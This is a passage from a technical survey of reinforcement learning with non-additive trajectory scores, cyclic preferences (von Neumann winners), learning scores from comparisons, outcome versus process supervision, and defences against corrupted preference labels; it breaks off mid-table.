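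Kar and colleagues prove that after K episodes with horizon H, the average squared length of the gradient is at most of order H^3.5/√K. If the horizon doubles, keeping the same bound takes 128 times as many episodes. Their proof allows for a reward at every step. With only a single score between 0 and 1 at the end, the same argument gives a bound of order H²/√K, and doubling the horizon takes 16 times as many episodes.

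A small gradient does not imply a good policy. In the example with L and R, suppose the agent has two memory states. It enters the first with probability α after L and β after R. It plays a with probability x in the first memory state and y in the second. Its value is then

½ + ½ · (α − β) · (x − y).

If α = β and x = y, all derivatives are zero, so training can stall at a value of ½ even though the best policy scores 1. At this point the memory contains no information about the start and the action ignores the memory, so changing only one of these doesn't improve the value. Random initial parameters avoid this exact point, but progress near it can be slow.

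Kar and colleagues compared their method on five small tasks with two others that train the memory to predict future observations. Their method did better on all five, although its performance fluctuated widely, especially in navigation. These tasks require memory because part of the state is hidden, such as the wear on a machine, so the results are only indirect evidence about trajectory scores. They also did not test a recurrent network trained directly on reward, the kind of network that did worse than learned reward machines in tests by Parac and colleagues.

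### Starting from a capable base model

A language model doesn't have to search from scratch, because pre-training makes some good answers likely. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, relate this advantage to computing time. In their setting, a complete answer y to a prompt x receives a score r(x, y), which need not divide into scores for individual steps. Training maximises the expected score minus β times the KL divergence from the base model, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the base model's. The optimal policy π* multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

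Their coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio of an answer's probability under π* to its probability under the base model. It is roughly the number of answers one must draw from the base model to get a good one. Suppose one answer scores 1, all others 0, and β = 0.05. Then C is about 100 if the base model gives the right answer 1% of the time, and about a million if it does so once in a million attempts.

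A stronger penalty reduces C but makes the target less useful. With β = 0.1 and a success rate of one in a million, C is about 22,000, but even the optimal policy gives the right answer just 2% of the time.

Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm that can use the model only by sampling needs at least on the order of C samples. A weak base model therefore increases computing time, but the number of answers the judge must score need not grow with C. Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws extra samples from the base model to narrow the search. It needs nearly as few scores as possible and runs in time polynomial in C. They also prove that methods that only change the training objective can't match this efficiency in polynomial time.

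Exploring token by token can reduce the running time further. If the base model picks each of 20 correct tokens with probability 1/2, it produces the whole answer only about once in a million attempts. Foster and colleagues show that the running time can depend on the model's coverage of individual tokens rather than whole answers, provided that the best attainable value from each point is a linear function of known features.

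These results are consistent with the hardness theorems. For a hard 3-SAT formula with few solutions, a model that guesses at random has an exponentially large C, and a model with a small C already finds solutions fairly often. Developers can estimate coverage before training by sampling trajectories. If none of 1,000 samples scores well, the success rate is probably below 0.3%.

The proofs assume that the model's probabilities have a log-linear form and that the answer alone determines the outcome, so they don't cover an agent whose tools return unpredictable results. The main algorithms extend to preferences because they already work with two answers at a time.

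### Choosing a method

In the table, |U| is the number of machine states, M the number of possible totals and C the coverage coefficient.

| Form of the score | Method | What the policy remembers | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Backward induction | Nothing beyond state and step | H · \|S\|² · \|A\| |
| Depends on a few past events | Reward machine | One of \|U\| machine states | H · \|S\|² · \|A\| · \|U\| |
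| Known function of an additive total | Running total | One of M totals | H · \|S\|² · \|A\| · M |
| Logistic function of an unknown total | Optimistic learning with running totals | Three rounded totals | Polynomial, but very large tables |
| Any score a program can compute, with a simulator | Tree search | The history, or visit counts if they are enough | Fixed budget per action; optimal only in the limit |
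| Any score available after each run | Policy gradient with learned memory | One of a fixed number of memory states | Polynomial for a small gradient, with no guarantee of a good policy |
| Score of a complete answer from a language model | Exploration guided by the base model | The text so far | Polynomial in C |

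## Choosing a policy when preferences form cycles

The methods so far assume that a trajectory score exists. No score can represent the preferences of a judge who prefers trajectory A to B, B to C and C to A, so "the policy with the highest expected score" is undefined.

### How cycles arise

Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, give the example of a judge who looks at a robot's position, speed and stability and prefers whichever option is better on two of the three. Suppose three runs have these ratings:

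| Run | Position | Speed | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A beats B on position and stability, B beats C on position and speed, and C beats A on speed and stability. No score u can represent these preferences, because it would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A).

Pooling comparisons from many evaluators can produce the same cycle even if each evaluator is consistent, as *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) also notes. If three judges each care about a different column of the table, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

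Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to such data still produces a score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with unlimited data and a fully flexible model, this score ranks options by their average win rate against the options in the data. Suppose judges pick run A over run B 80% of the time, B over C 70% and C over A 60%. If the three runs are equally common in the data, A ranks first, with an average win rate of 57% (counting a comparison with itself as a tie). A policy trained on this score would always produce A, although C beats A. If 60% of the recorded runs resemble C and the rest are split equally between A and B, the model ranks B first, although A beats B 80% of the time.

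### The von Neumann winner

Let M[τ, τ′] be the probability that the judge picks τ over τ′. A von Neumann winner is a policy π that solves

max over π of min over π′ of E[ M[τ, τ′] ],

where π produces τ and a rival policy π′ produces τ′. In other words, it has the highest guaranteed win rate against any rival.

The highest win rate v that a policy can guarantee is always one half. By symmetry, a rival can hold any opponent to a win rate of 1 − v. These two rates are equal by the minimax theorem for two-player games, so v = ½.

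In the example, let p_A, p_B and p_C be the probabilities that a mixture produces each run. To win half the time against A, the mixture must satisfy 0.1 · p_C = 0.3 · p_B, because C beats A with probability 0.1 above one half and B beats A with probability 0.3 below one half. To win half the time against B, it must satisfy 0.3 · p_A = 0.2 · p_C. Since the probabilities sum to 1, p_A = 1/3, p_B = 1/6 and p_C = 1/2.

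| Policy | Win rate against A | Against B | Against C | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Always B | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Always C | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| One third each | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Von Neumann winner | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Copies of C in the data do not matter here, because they would only share C's probability of one half.

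Adding an option can have an odd effect on the von Neumann winner. With only A and B available, it always produces A. Adding C raises the probability of B from 0 to 1/6, although B has not improved. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) makes the same point with an evenly balanced cycle, where the probability rises from 0 to 1/3.

The von Neumann winner can also be a poor choice when a score does exist. Suppose a safe plan always scores 1, while a risky plan scores 10 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. The risky plan has three times the expected score, but under Bradley–Terry it wins only 48.8% of comparisons, so the von Neumann winner is the safe plan. When choices follow Bradley–Terry, Colaço Carr and colleagues suggest estimating score differences and using them as payoffs instead of win probabilities. The winner is then the policy with the highest expected score.

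### A game between policies with memory

Wang and colleagues turn the search for a von Neumann winner into a game. Two players each control their own copy of the decision process and cannot see the other's. Each player can base an action on everything that has happened so far in their own episode. At the end, the judge compares the two trajectories. If neither player can gain by changing policy, both policies are von Neumann winners.

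A fixed start and deterministic actions make memory unnecessary when a score exists, but not when preferences form cycles. Suppose an agent passes the same junction twice and chooses a or b each time. The judge always prefers aa to ab, ab to bb, and bb to aa, and prefers all three to ba. The von Neumann winner produces aa, ab and bb one third of the time each. It chooses a on the first pass with probability 2/3. It must remember that choice on the second pass, because after a it chooses a or b with equal probability, and after b it always chooses b.

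A Markov policy can't make the second choice depend on the first, so it can't mix all three good trajectories without sometimes producing ba. The best Markov policy plays a with probability 0.55 at the first visit and 0.38 at the second, which guarantees a win rate of only 0.38. Every Markov policy therefore loses to some other policy more than half the time.

Computing a von Neumann winner is also at least as hard as planning with a score. Suppose the judge in the earlier 3-SAT process prefers any satisfying assignment to any non-satisfying one, and otherwise picks either with equal probability. If the formula has a satisfying assignment, a von Neumann winner must always produce one, so finding a winner is NP-hard.

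### When only the final state matters

The problem becomes tractable if the judge compares only the final states of episodes. In Wang and colleagues' example, a robot cleans a kitchen and judges compare the kitchens afterwards. If the rival policy is fixed, each final state has a fixed chance of winning. That chance acts as a reward at the end of the episode, so backward induction finds a Markov policy that does best against this rival.

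The rival is not fixed during training, however, so Wang and colleagues use algorithms for adversarial decision processes, in which the transitions stay the same but an opponent may change the rewards in every episode. These algorithms guarantee low regret compared with the best fixed Markov policy. The method works as follows:

1. Run one such algorithm for each player, and let each choose a policy for the next episode.
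2. Run both policies and ask the judge to compare the final states.
3. Give the winning player's algorithm a reward of 1 for its last action and the other a reward of 0.
4. After K episodes, return a policy that draws one of the first player's K policies at random for each new episode.

When the states and actions can be listed in a table, about |S|² · |A| · H³/ε² comparisons are enough to ensure that no rival policy beats the chosen one more than (1 + ε)/2 of the time. The computation is efficient, but it needs many comparisons. With |S| = 10 states, |A| = 4 actions, a horizon of H = 20 steps and ε = 0.1, which limits rivals to winning 55% of the time, the formula gives 320 million before constants and logarithmic factors. For large processes with a known linear structure, the bound grows as H¹⁴, so doubling the horizon multiplies it by 16,384.

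The returned policy needs memory because it must keep following the policy it has drawn. To replace it with a Markov policy, a designer can run it many times, without a judge, and copy how often it takes each action in each state at each step. The Markov policy reaches the final states with nearly the same probabilities as the original, and only the final states matter here. Wang and colleagues state that about |S| · |A|/ε² runs are enough, but their proof needs H² times as many.

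Adding a short summary of the past to the state lets the final-state method also cover some preferences about what happened along the way, such as whether the robot broke anything.

### Learning from comparisons of entire trajectories

For preferences that may depend on everything in both trajectories, Wang and colleagues adapt a method called optimistic maximum likelihood estimation. The learner starts with a set of candidate models for the transitions and another for the judge's preferences. In each round it does the following:

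1. Keep every candidate that explains the data almost as well as the best one.
2. Among all policies and remaining candidates, find the combination with the highest guaranteed win rate.
3. Find the rival that does best against this policy under the candidate most favourable to the rival.
4. Run both policies, ask the judge to compare the results, and add the answer to the data.

Finally, the method returns a random mixture of the policies from step 2. If those policies looked better than they were, the rivals from step 3 reveal the error, and the new comparisons rule out the candidate models that caused it. The number of comparisons grows as 1/ε² and depends on how complex the candidate models are, not directly on the number of trajectories.

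(Where preferences do come from a score, Wang and colleagues instead convert the comparisons into rewards for an ordinary learning algorithm.)

This theorem bounds the amount of data needed but not the computing time. Steps 2 and 3 search over policies with memory and over all remaining candidates, so they include the NP-hard problem above. An earlier algorithm from *Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) has the same weakness. It keeps a set of policies that may still be near-optimal and runs the pair expected to be most informative. Its regret over K episodes grows only as √K, but Wang and colleagues remark that it is computationally inefficient even for small tables of states and actions.

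Chen and colleagues assume that some policy wins at least half the time against every other. Wang and colleagues point out that this assumption always holds, even when preferences form cycles, because the policy may be random.

*Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) reports that no algorithm for preference feedback at the time combined slowly growing worst-case regret with efficient computation, even when the states and actions were few enough to list in a table. Searching through all the models that still fit whole-trajectory data took time at least exponential in the episode length.

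### Comparing single steps in the long run

Colaço Carr and colleagues avoid the need for memory and the hardness of optimal planning by having the judge compare single steps instead of whole trajectories. In their Markov decision contest, a margin M((s, a), (s′, a′)) measures how strongly the judge prefers action a in state s to action a′ in state s′. These preferences may form cycles. Episodes do not end, and the contest compares policies by their long-run averages.

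The occupancy measure x(s, a) of a policy is the share of all steps that it spends in state s taking action a. If a rival has occupancy measure x′, the policy's average margin is

Σ x(s, a) · x′(s′, a′) · M((s, a), (s′, a′)),

summed over all pairs of steps. The order of events doesn't appear in this formula, so two policies with the same shares are equally good against every rival.

A stationary Markov policy, which ignores even the step number, can reproduce the shares of any policy with memory. In state s, it takes action a with probability x(s, a) divided by the share of time spent in s. For example, a policy that alternates between two actions in a single state needs memory, but choosing between them with a fair coin toss produces the same shares.

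Policies don't need memory here because preferences between them are assumed to be averages of preferences between single steps. The proof also requires the process to be unichain, meaning that no deterministic stationary policy can split the states into separate regions where the agent may remain forever. This ensures that the long-run shares exist for stationary policies and don't depend on where the agent starts.

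A similar argument works for episodes of H steps. We can treat the probability of beating a fixed rival trajectory as a score. If this score passes the tail-swap test for every rival, some Markov policy is a von Neumann winner. The score would pass if the judge applied the two-out-of-three rule to random single moments from each run and averaged the verdicts, but generally not if the judge added up each feature over the complete run before applying the rule.

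### Solving a contest

The von Neumann winner of a contest is the solution of a linear program with |S||A| + |S| + 1 variables and 2|S||A| + |S| + 1 constraints. For 10 states and 4 actions, that is 51 variables and 91 constraints. The standard program for such a game would have to cover all 4¹⁰ deterministic policies, which is more than a million.

The smaller program works because a set of shares is a possible occupancy measure exactly when the agent enters each state as often as it leaves it. A small linear program then finds the best rival to a given policy. Linear programming duality turns this inner minimisation into a maximisation, which can be merged with the search for the policy. Solving a contest therefore takes polynomial time, as does solving an ordinary decision process.

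For larger problems, Colaço Carr and colleagues propose Hedged Policy Iteration. In each round, the algorithm rewards a step according to its average margin over the current policy's steps, estimates the long-run value of every action, and shifts probability towards the better actions. The policy can keep cycling from round to round, so the algorithm returns one whose shares are the average over all rounds. After K rounds, the average margin of the best rival over this policy is at most of order 1/√K, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. This result also requires that the process not get stuck visiting states in a fixed rotation.

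Colaço Carr and colleagues tested two versions of the algorithm on 13 simulated robot tasks, with episodes of up to 2,048 steps. They report that each version's 95% confidence interval for learning efficiency exceeds or overlaps that of an earlier method, Self-Play Preference Optimization, on 12 of the 13 tasks, but overlap is weak evidence of an advantage. One version was clearly better on eight tasks and the other on nine, and each was clearly worse on one.

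Eleven of the tasks had an ordinary reward and so no cycles. Both versions were clearly better on the two cyclic tasks. In one, the judge of a walking robot preferred height to speed, speed to stability, and stability to height. The best policy spends a third of its time on each, and the trained policies moved towards that balance. Their remaining distance from the optimum is uncertain because the researchers estimated it by training a rival, and a better rival might exist.

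The earlier method also had less information. It is designed for one preference per trajectory, so it averaged the feedback over the episode, while the new algorithm received feedback on every step. Averaging over longer windows reduced performance in most environments. The new algorithm's advantage therefore probably comes largely from the more detailed feedback, which a judge who compares only complete runs does not provide.

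### Goals without cycles that no reward expresses

Preferences without cycles may still not fit any score. Suppose a hospital ranks robot policies by their probability of injuring someone and uses speed only to break ties. Policy A is slow and safe, B is fast and safe, and C is certain to injure someone. The hospital prefers B to A and A to C. If a score expressed these preferences, some random mixture of B and C would be exactly as good as A. But no mixture is, because any mixture that includes C is worse than A and B alone is better.

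Therefore, no trajectory score, additive or not, can express this goal, yet an optimal policy exists. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2024) proves that one exists in the Direct Preference Process, a general model in which a judge ranks probability distributions over trajectories. The ranking must cover every pair, contain no cycles and be consistent. It is consistent if, whenever distribution B is at least as good as distribution A, mixing each with the same third distribution in the same proportion doesn't reverse their order.

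Under these conditions, some deterministic policy is optimal after every possible history, though it may need memory. Without consistency, such a policy may not exist. For example, a judge may want an action to be rare when evaluating a policy from the start, but frequent once the episode has begun in a particular way. The best policy at the start is then no longer best later.

Planning for the hospital can be simple if injuries and time are both sums over steps. Backward induction can then store the expected total of each for every state. It finds the actions with the lowest expected number of injuries and picks the fastest of them. When an episode can include at most one injury, that expected number equals the probability of injury, and the resulting policy is Markov.

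## Learning the score from comparisons

When a judge's choices do follow a score, the usual way to estimate it is maximum likelihood. For each candidate score u, the learner computes the probability of the recorded choices under the Bradley–Terry model, and it picks the candidate with the highest probability. In logarithms, the learner maximises

Σ log σ(u(winner) − u(loser)),

where σ is the logistic function and the sum runs over all comparisons. If the judge picks one run over another 73 times out of 100, the estimated difference in score is ln(73/27) ≈ 1.

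The formula contains only differences in u, so adding a constant to u changes nothing. If the data compare A with B and C with D, but never a member of one pair with a member of the other, no amount of such data determines the distance between the pairs. Assuming that u(τ) = w · f(τ) for known features f connects the pairs, because every comparison then carries information about the same weights w. The log-likelihood is also concave in w, so standard methods find its maximum quickly. However, when the judge picks the same trajectory every time, the likelihood keeps rising as the estimated difference grows. Pacchiano and colleagues therefore penalise large weights and cap their size.

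Large score differences are hard to measure. With n comparisons of one pair, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 1/√(n · p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the better run wins. For n = 100, it is 0.2 if the scores are equal and 1.2 if they differ by 5, because the judge then picks the better run more than 99% of the time. Reducing the error from 1.2 to 0.2 takes 38 times as many comparisons. The slope of the logistic curve is p(1 − p), and every preference theorem below contains a constant that grows as this slope falls.

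### One label per trajectory

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, by Ren and Xie, gives the shortfall of order H² · √(C/n) mentioned earlier for additive scores with one noisy label of the total per trajectory. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1 and coverage is good, about H⁴/ε² trajectories are therefore necessary and sufficient to find a policy within ε of the best, up to logarithmic factors. When the data include the reward at each step, an earlier lower bound is of order H³/ε². With H = 20 and ε = 1, these figures are 160,000 and 8,000 trajectories, ignoring constant factors.

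The proof of the lower bound uses a chain with a single state per step and two actions:

1. At each step, one action earns Δ more than the other. The learner does not know which.
2. The label is either H or 0, and the chance of H is the trajectory's total divided by H. Switching one action to the better one raises this chance by only Δ/H.
3. Detecting so small a change takes about H²/Δ² trajectories.
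4. A learner that cannot tell the actions apart loses about HΔ in total, up to a constant. To keep the loss below ε, it must detect gaps of about Δ = ε/H, which takes H⁴/ε² trajectories.

The chain has no uncertain transitions, and the data contain each action half the time, so the need for many trajectories comes entirely from the labels. With per-step labels, every trajectory would test every step, and about H²/ε² trajectories would be enough on this chain. The single extra factor of H comes from comparing the worst cases over all problems. Noise in the labels also increases the number of trajectories needed. If the label were the exact total, a few dozen random trajectories would normally be enough for a 20-step chain, because the learner could find the rewards by solving linear equations.

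The method that attains the bound fits per-step rewards whose totals match the labels. It evaluates its current policy pessimistically, using rewards and values that fit the data but make the policy look bad relative to the recorded behaviour. It then shifts probability towards the better actions. Each round requires a joint search over all candidate rewards and value functions. The theorems bound the number of trajectories needed but not the time this search takes.

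To learn from comparisons, Ren and Xie replace the squared error in the reward fit with the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood. The bound keeps its form but gains a factor determined by the flattest part of the link function. They treat this factor as a constant, but it depends on H. Under the basic Bradley–Terry formula, two 20-step trajectories can differ by 20 points, and the factor raises the required number of comparisons about a billion times. The bound is very pessimistic for data in which most pairs are closely matched.

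If the judge is instead less sensitive to each point in longer episodes, so that the best possible trajectory beats the worst 73% of the time whatever the horizon, the published bound grows as H⁶/ε². A small change to the proof, giving the preference loss its own weight in the objective, brings the bound back to H⁴/ε² because the flatness of the curve then affects only a smaller term. So preferences keep the leading rate, provided that the judge's choices between the best and worst trajectories stay uncertain as episodes get longer.

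### Outcome and process supervision

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that outcome supervision (one label per trajectory) is statistically no harder than process supervision (one label per step), up to polynomial factors in H. This is consistent with the previous result, because the theorem rules out an exponential gap but allows a gap of one factor of H.

Jia and colleagues' method uses half the data to fit per-step rewards, fills in the missing rewards in the other half, and passes the result to any offline learning algorithm. On the scale used above, with each reward between 0 and 1, the reward fit needs at most about H⁵/ε² trajectories. Ren and Xie's method reduces this bound by a factor of H. Jia and colleagues also bound only the amount of data, not the running time, which depends on the fit and on the algorithm that follows.

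An exponential gap looked plausible because errors in the fitted rewards can cancel on the recorded trajectories but add up under a new policy. If the data come from random choices between two actions at each of 20 steps, any particular sequence of actions makes up about a millionth of the trajectories. A new policy that always plays that sequence makes it 2²⁰ times as common as in the data, but makes each single action at most twice as common. The theorem depends only on this smaller ratio, the coverage constant C.

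The proof uses the same idea as the tail-swap test. When a Markov policy produces the data, what happens after a state doesn't depend on how the agent reached it, so the data combine each beginning with many tails. If the errors nearly cancel in all these combinations, the error must be almost the same for every beginning that reaches the state, and almost the same for every tail that follows it. A new policy that recombines these pieces therefore can't build up a large error. The argument gives no advantage for a language model whose state is the whole text so far, because the single-step ratio is then as large as the trajectory ratio.

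Developers often label steps by restarting the agent at an intermediate point and averaging the outcomes. The label can be Q, the average total reward from that point on after a given action, or the advantage, which is Q minus its average over the actions the agent would normally take there. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage is safe to use as a label, unlike Q.

Suppose action a gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing afterwards, while b gives nothing immediately and 0.9 at the next step, where there is only one action. The best choice is a. With Q as the reward, a totals 1 + 0 = 1 and b totals 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, because the later reward counts twice. With advantages as the reward instead, a scores 0.05 and b scores −0.05 if the agent normally picks them equally often, and the next step adds zero to both. In general, the old policy's advantages, summed over the actions a new policy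 takes, equal on average the new policy's improvement over the old one, so maximising this sum also maximises the original total reward.

### Scores that require every step to succeed

In the all-success objective, each step either succeeds or fails, and the trajectory scores 1 only if all H steps succeed. Planning is easy when the per-step results are known, because backward induction can multiply chances of success instead of adding rewards, and the best policy needs no memory. Ren and Xie prove that learning the score from whole-trajectory labels can still take exponentially many trajectories.

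Their hard instance is the earlier search for one hidden sequence of H actions that scores 1 while all others score 0, except that the learner can't choose which sequences to try. The data come from random choices between two actions at each step, so each trajectory matches the hidden sequence with probability 1/2ᴴ. With n trajectories, the expected loss in the worst case is at least

¼ · (1 − n · 2^(1−H)).

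For 20 steps, getting this loss below 1/8 takes more than 262,000 trajectories, even though each correct action occurs in half of them. With per-step labels, one trajectory would be enough, because wherever a step failed, the other action is correct.

The score is still hard to learn from comparisons, because almost every recorded pair consists of two failures, and under Bradley–Terry the judge chooses either failure with equal probability. This is the reverse of the earlier case, in which the judge's score was easy to learn but NP-hard to optimise.

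Some non-additive scores are learnable from whole-trajectory labels, and Ren and Xie use two coefficients to identify them. The reward process coefficient is large if very different per-step rewards can produce nearly the same trajectory labels. On the all-success chain with H steps, it is at least H · 2^(H−1), or about 10 million for 20 steps. The Bellman inverse coefficient is large if differences between rewards nearly vanish when the planner computes values backwards. In the all-success case, a difference at one step counts only if the remaining steps succeed. This coefficient is at most 4 if the chance that they succeed is always at least one half. It can grow exponentially with H if that chance falls at every step.

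When both coefficients are moderate, the required number of trajectories is polynomial in H. The theorem also assumes that the learner knows the rule for combining the steps, and that the rule is linear in the value of the remaining steps and never magnifies it. This rules out using the highest reward at any single step as the score. The theorem also excludes a total that stops at the first reward of zero or less, because the cut-off is too abrupt. Such a total also gives little information about the individual rewards, since rewards of 1, 1 and −1 give the same score as ten rewards of 0.1.

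Under these assumptions, every score they allow has an optimal policy that is Markov. The theorem covers numerical labels, not comparisons, and it bounds the amount of data needed but not the running time.

### Scores linear in trajectory features

Pacchiano and colleagues cover comparisons and policies with memory. They assume that the score is w · f(τ), with d known features of the whole trajectory and unknown weights. A feature may be anything computable from the trajectory, such as whether a robot has visited every room. Their learner acts and asks for comparisons as it goes:

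1. Fit the weights to all comparisons so far.
2. Keep every policy that could still be optimal, given the uncertainty in the weights.
3. Among these, run the two policies whose average features differ most in directions that earlier comparisons have left uncertain.
4. Ask the judge to compare the two trajectories.

If the transitions are known, the bound on regret over T rounds grows as d · √T, ignoring logarithms and constants. It does not depend on the number of states, and it depends on the horizon only through the size of the features. One of the constants grows exponentially with the largest possible score, again because the logistic curve is flat at its ends. If the learner must also estimate the transitions, the bound gains terms that still grow as √T but contain powers of H and of the numbers of states and actions.

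The bound doesn't depend on the number of policies with memory, which is so large that even its logarithm exceeds 10³¹ for the process with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps. Only policies that are optimal for some choice of weights matter, and similar weights have nearly interchangeable optimal policies. With ten features and a grid of 100 values for each weight, 10²⁰ policies can represent all the policies that matter. Statistical bounds depend on the logarithm of this number, which is about 46.

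The theorems do not bound the time the algorithm takes to find its policies. Like the first algorithm of Chatterji and colleagues, it may have to solve a problem as hard as 3-SAT. This can happen even with a single feature, if it records whether the actions satisfy a formula.

### Recorded comparisons and general scores

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) allows any bounded trajectory score from a known class, learns only from recorded comparisons, and searches over all policies with memory. Its algorithm keeps every score that fits the comparisons almost as well as the best one. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value over these scores, measured relative to the average score of some reference behaviour. The reference is necessary because comparisons do not determine the level of a single trajectory's score. If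 the reference is the behaviour that produced one side of the recorded pairs, the new policy is, with high probability, at least as good as that behaviour.

The number of comparisons needed grows as 1/ε², multiplied by the complexity of the class of scores and by a measure of coverage. For a completely general score, this measure is the ratio for whole trajectories, which can be exponential in H. The planning step is computationally hard in general, according to Zhan and colleagues. They suggest a practical version that turns the limits on the candidate scores into a penalty, but the guarantee covers only the original version.

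They also prove that learning from preferences can be harder than learning from rewards. Even if the score is additive and the data cover every step well, the loss can stay above a positive constant no matter how many comparisons the data contain. Per-step rewards with the same coverage would be enough to learn a good policy.

This is consistent with the guarantees of Ren and Xie and of Jia and colleagues, even though those need only step coverage. A two-step example shows how. Suppose that every recorded trajectory is either ab or ba, half the time each. In one world, a earns 1 and b earns 0 at both steps. In another, b earns 1 and a earns 0. All recorded trajectories score 1 in both worlds, so every comparison is equally likely to go either way. The best policy plays aa in the first world and bb in the second, and any learner loses at least 1 out of 2 points in one of them.

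Each action occurs half the time at each step, so step coverage is good. But the second action always depends on the first, so a policy with memory must have produced the data. Ren and Xie and Jia and colleagues assume a Markov policy, which would also have produced the missing trajectories aa and bb. Zhan and colleagues allow any distribution of trajectories. Anyone who collects comparisons for an additive score should therefore randomise actions independently at each step, given the current state.

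### Turning comparisons into rewards

The method that Wang and colleagues use to convert comparisons into rewards is a preference-to-reward interface between the judge and an existing learning algorithm. It begins with a set of candidate scores and one reference trajectory, τ₀, from a random policy. Whenever the algorithm requests the score of a trajectory τ, the interface does the following:

1. If all remaining candidates nearly agree on u(τ) − u(τ₀), return that difference without asking the judge.
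2. Otherwise, ask for many comparisons of τ with τ₀ and convert the share of wins into a difference in score.
3. Return this difference, and discard the candidates that no longer fit the answers collected so far.

Converting win rates into gaps between scores requires a known link function. If even two link functions are possible, the same win rates can imply different gaps, and the optimal policy may be impossible to determine.

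Learning from comparisons takes the same number of runs in the environment as the existing algorithm with numerical scores. The number of comparisons is of order D²/(α² · g²), where D measures how many trajectories can have scores that the learner predicts badly, α is the smallest slope of the link function, and g is the error the algorithm tolerates in each score. For scores linear in d features, D is about d. With ten features, scores that span a range of 1, and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives about 25 million comparisons before constants and logarithms. Many of these comparisons repeat the same pair, so the judge must answer independently each time.

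The interface therefore requires an algorithm that tolerates small errors. Standard methods for small tables of states and actions tolerate errors of about ε/H without extra overhead. Wang and colleagues can make any other algorithm tolerate errors of about one divided by its number of runs, but the number of comparisons then grows with the square of the number of runs.

The algorithm must also work with a single score per trajectory. Ordinary algorithms need a reward at every step, and the interface can supply these rewards only if the judge compares single steps. If the score is not additive, the algorithm still has to find a policy with memory when one is needed. The theorem bounds the number of runs and comparisons, so any guarantee on running time has to come from the algorithm.

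## Guarding against corrupted comparisons

The guarantees for learning a score assume that every recorded choice comes from the judge and follows the link function. But an evaluator may click at random to finish sooner, and someone with an interest in the outcome may plant false answers.

### Noise, flipped labels and altered trajectories

Even an honest judge sometimes picks the lower-scoring trajectory, and the learner needs these choices to estimate the gap between the two trajectories' scores. Corruption adds to this ordinary randomness in the judge's choices.

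Random label noise flips every label with the same probability. At a flip rate of 10%, a true win rate of 73% appears as 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.27 ≈ 68%, which shrinks the estimated gap from 1 to about 0.78. The better trajectory still wins more often, and a learner that knows the flip rate can correct for the shrinkage.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SquareχPO*, study a stronger form called Huber label corruption. Each label has a fixed probability of coming from an arbitrary distribution instead of from the judge. An attacker can choose the bad labels, but not which comparisons receive them. Other work lets the attacker flip the labels of any comparisons, up to a limit.

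*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) considers a still stronger attacker, who inspects all N records and changes up to εN of them in any way, including the trajectories themselves. Here ε is the contamination fraction. With 100,000 comparisons and ε = 1%, the attacker can rewrite 1,000 records.

No method can fully correct for corrupted labels. Suppose a judge is indifferent between two runs. By changing 1% of the labels, an attacker can raise the first run's win rate to 51%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.04. The data then look exactly like clean data from a judge who slightly prefers that run, so collecting more data doesn't help. At best, the error is proportional to ε.

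### Trimming the least plausible labels

Ordinary maximum likelihood is vulnerable to corrupted labels because a single label can weigh heavily. If the fitted scores of two trajectories differ by 5, a label that matches their order lowers the log-likelihood by 0.007, while one that reverses it lowers the log-likelihood by 5. A few reversed labels can therefore shift the whole fit in their direction.

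Mandal and colleagues start with a trimmed likelihood, looking for the score and the subset of (1 − ε)N comparisons that together have the highest likelihood. An exact search is hard in general, so their algorithm alternates between keeping the comparisons that are most plausible under the current score and refitting the score to them. It stops when the improvement falls below ε². The result may not be the best solution, but they prove that it is close enough for their guarantee.

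Altered trajectories need extra treatment because extreme features can distort the fit even when the label looks plausible. Before trimming any labels, the algorithm estimates how the features normally vary, rescales them to vary equally in all directions, and removes the outliers.

Trimming also distorts clean data. If a judge picks one run over another 730 times out of 1,000, the estimated gap is 1. The 50 least plausible labels are all among the 270 minority choices, so removing them raises the estimate to 1.2. A designer who sets ε far too high will therefore overestimate the gaps.

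When the data cover only some behaviours, the algorithm plans pessimistically, as Zhan and colleagues do with clean data. It builds a confidence set of all scores whose average log-likelihood is close enough to that of the trimmed estimate. It then finds the least favourable score in the set, relative to some reference behaviour, and computes a good policy for that score with an existing planner that tolerates corrupted data.

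The margin for the confidence set is 6εH√d, plus a term that vanishes as the data grow, where d is the number of features per step. A score of zero for every trajectory predicts a coin toss each time, so it never falls short of the best fit by more than ln 2 ≈ 0.69. For H = 20 and d = 10, the margin exceeds 0.69 once ε is above about 0.2%, and the confidence set then always includes the zero score, under which no policy is better than the reference. The pessimistic criterion therefore cannot rank any new policy above the reference, so the guarantee is informative only for very small ε or short episodes.

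### Three coverage conditions

How fast the loss grows with ε depends on what the recorded trajectories cover:

| Condition on the data | Loss grows as | Loss if ε falls from 1% to 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
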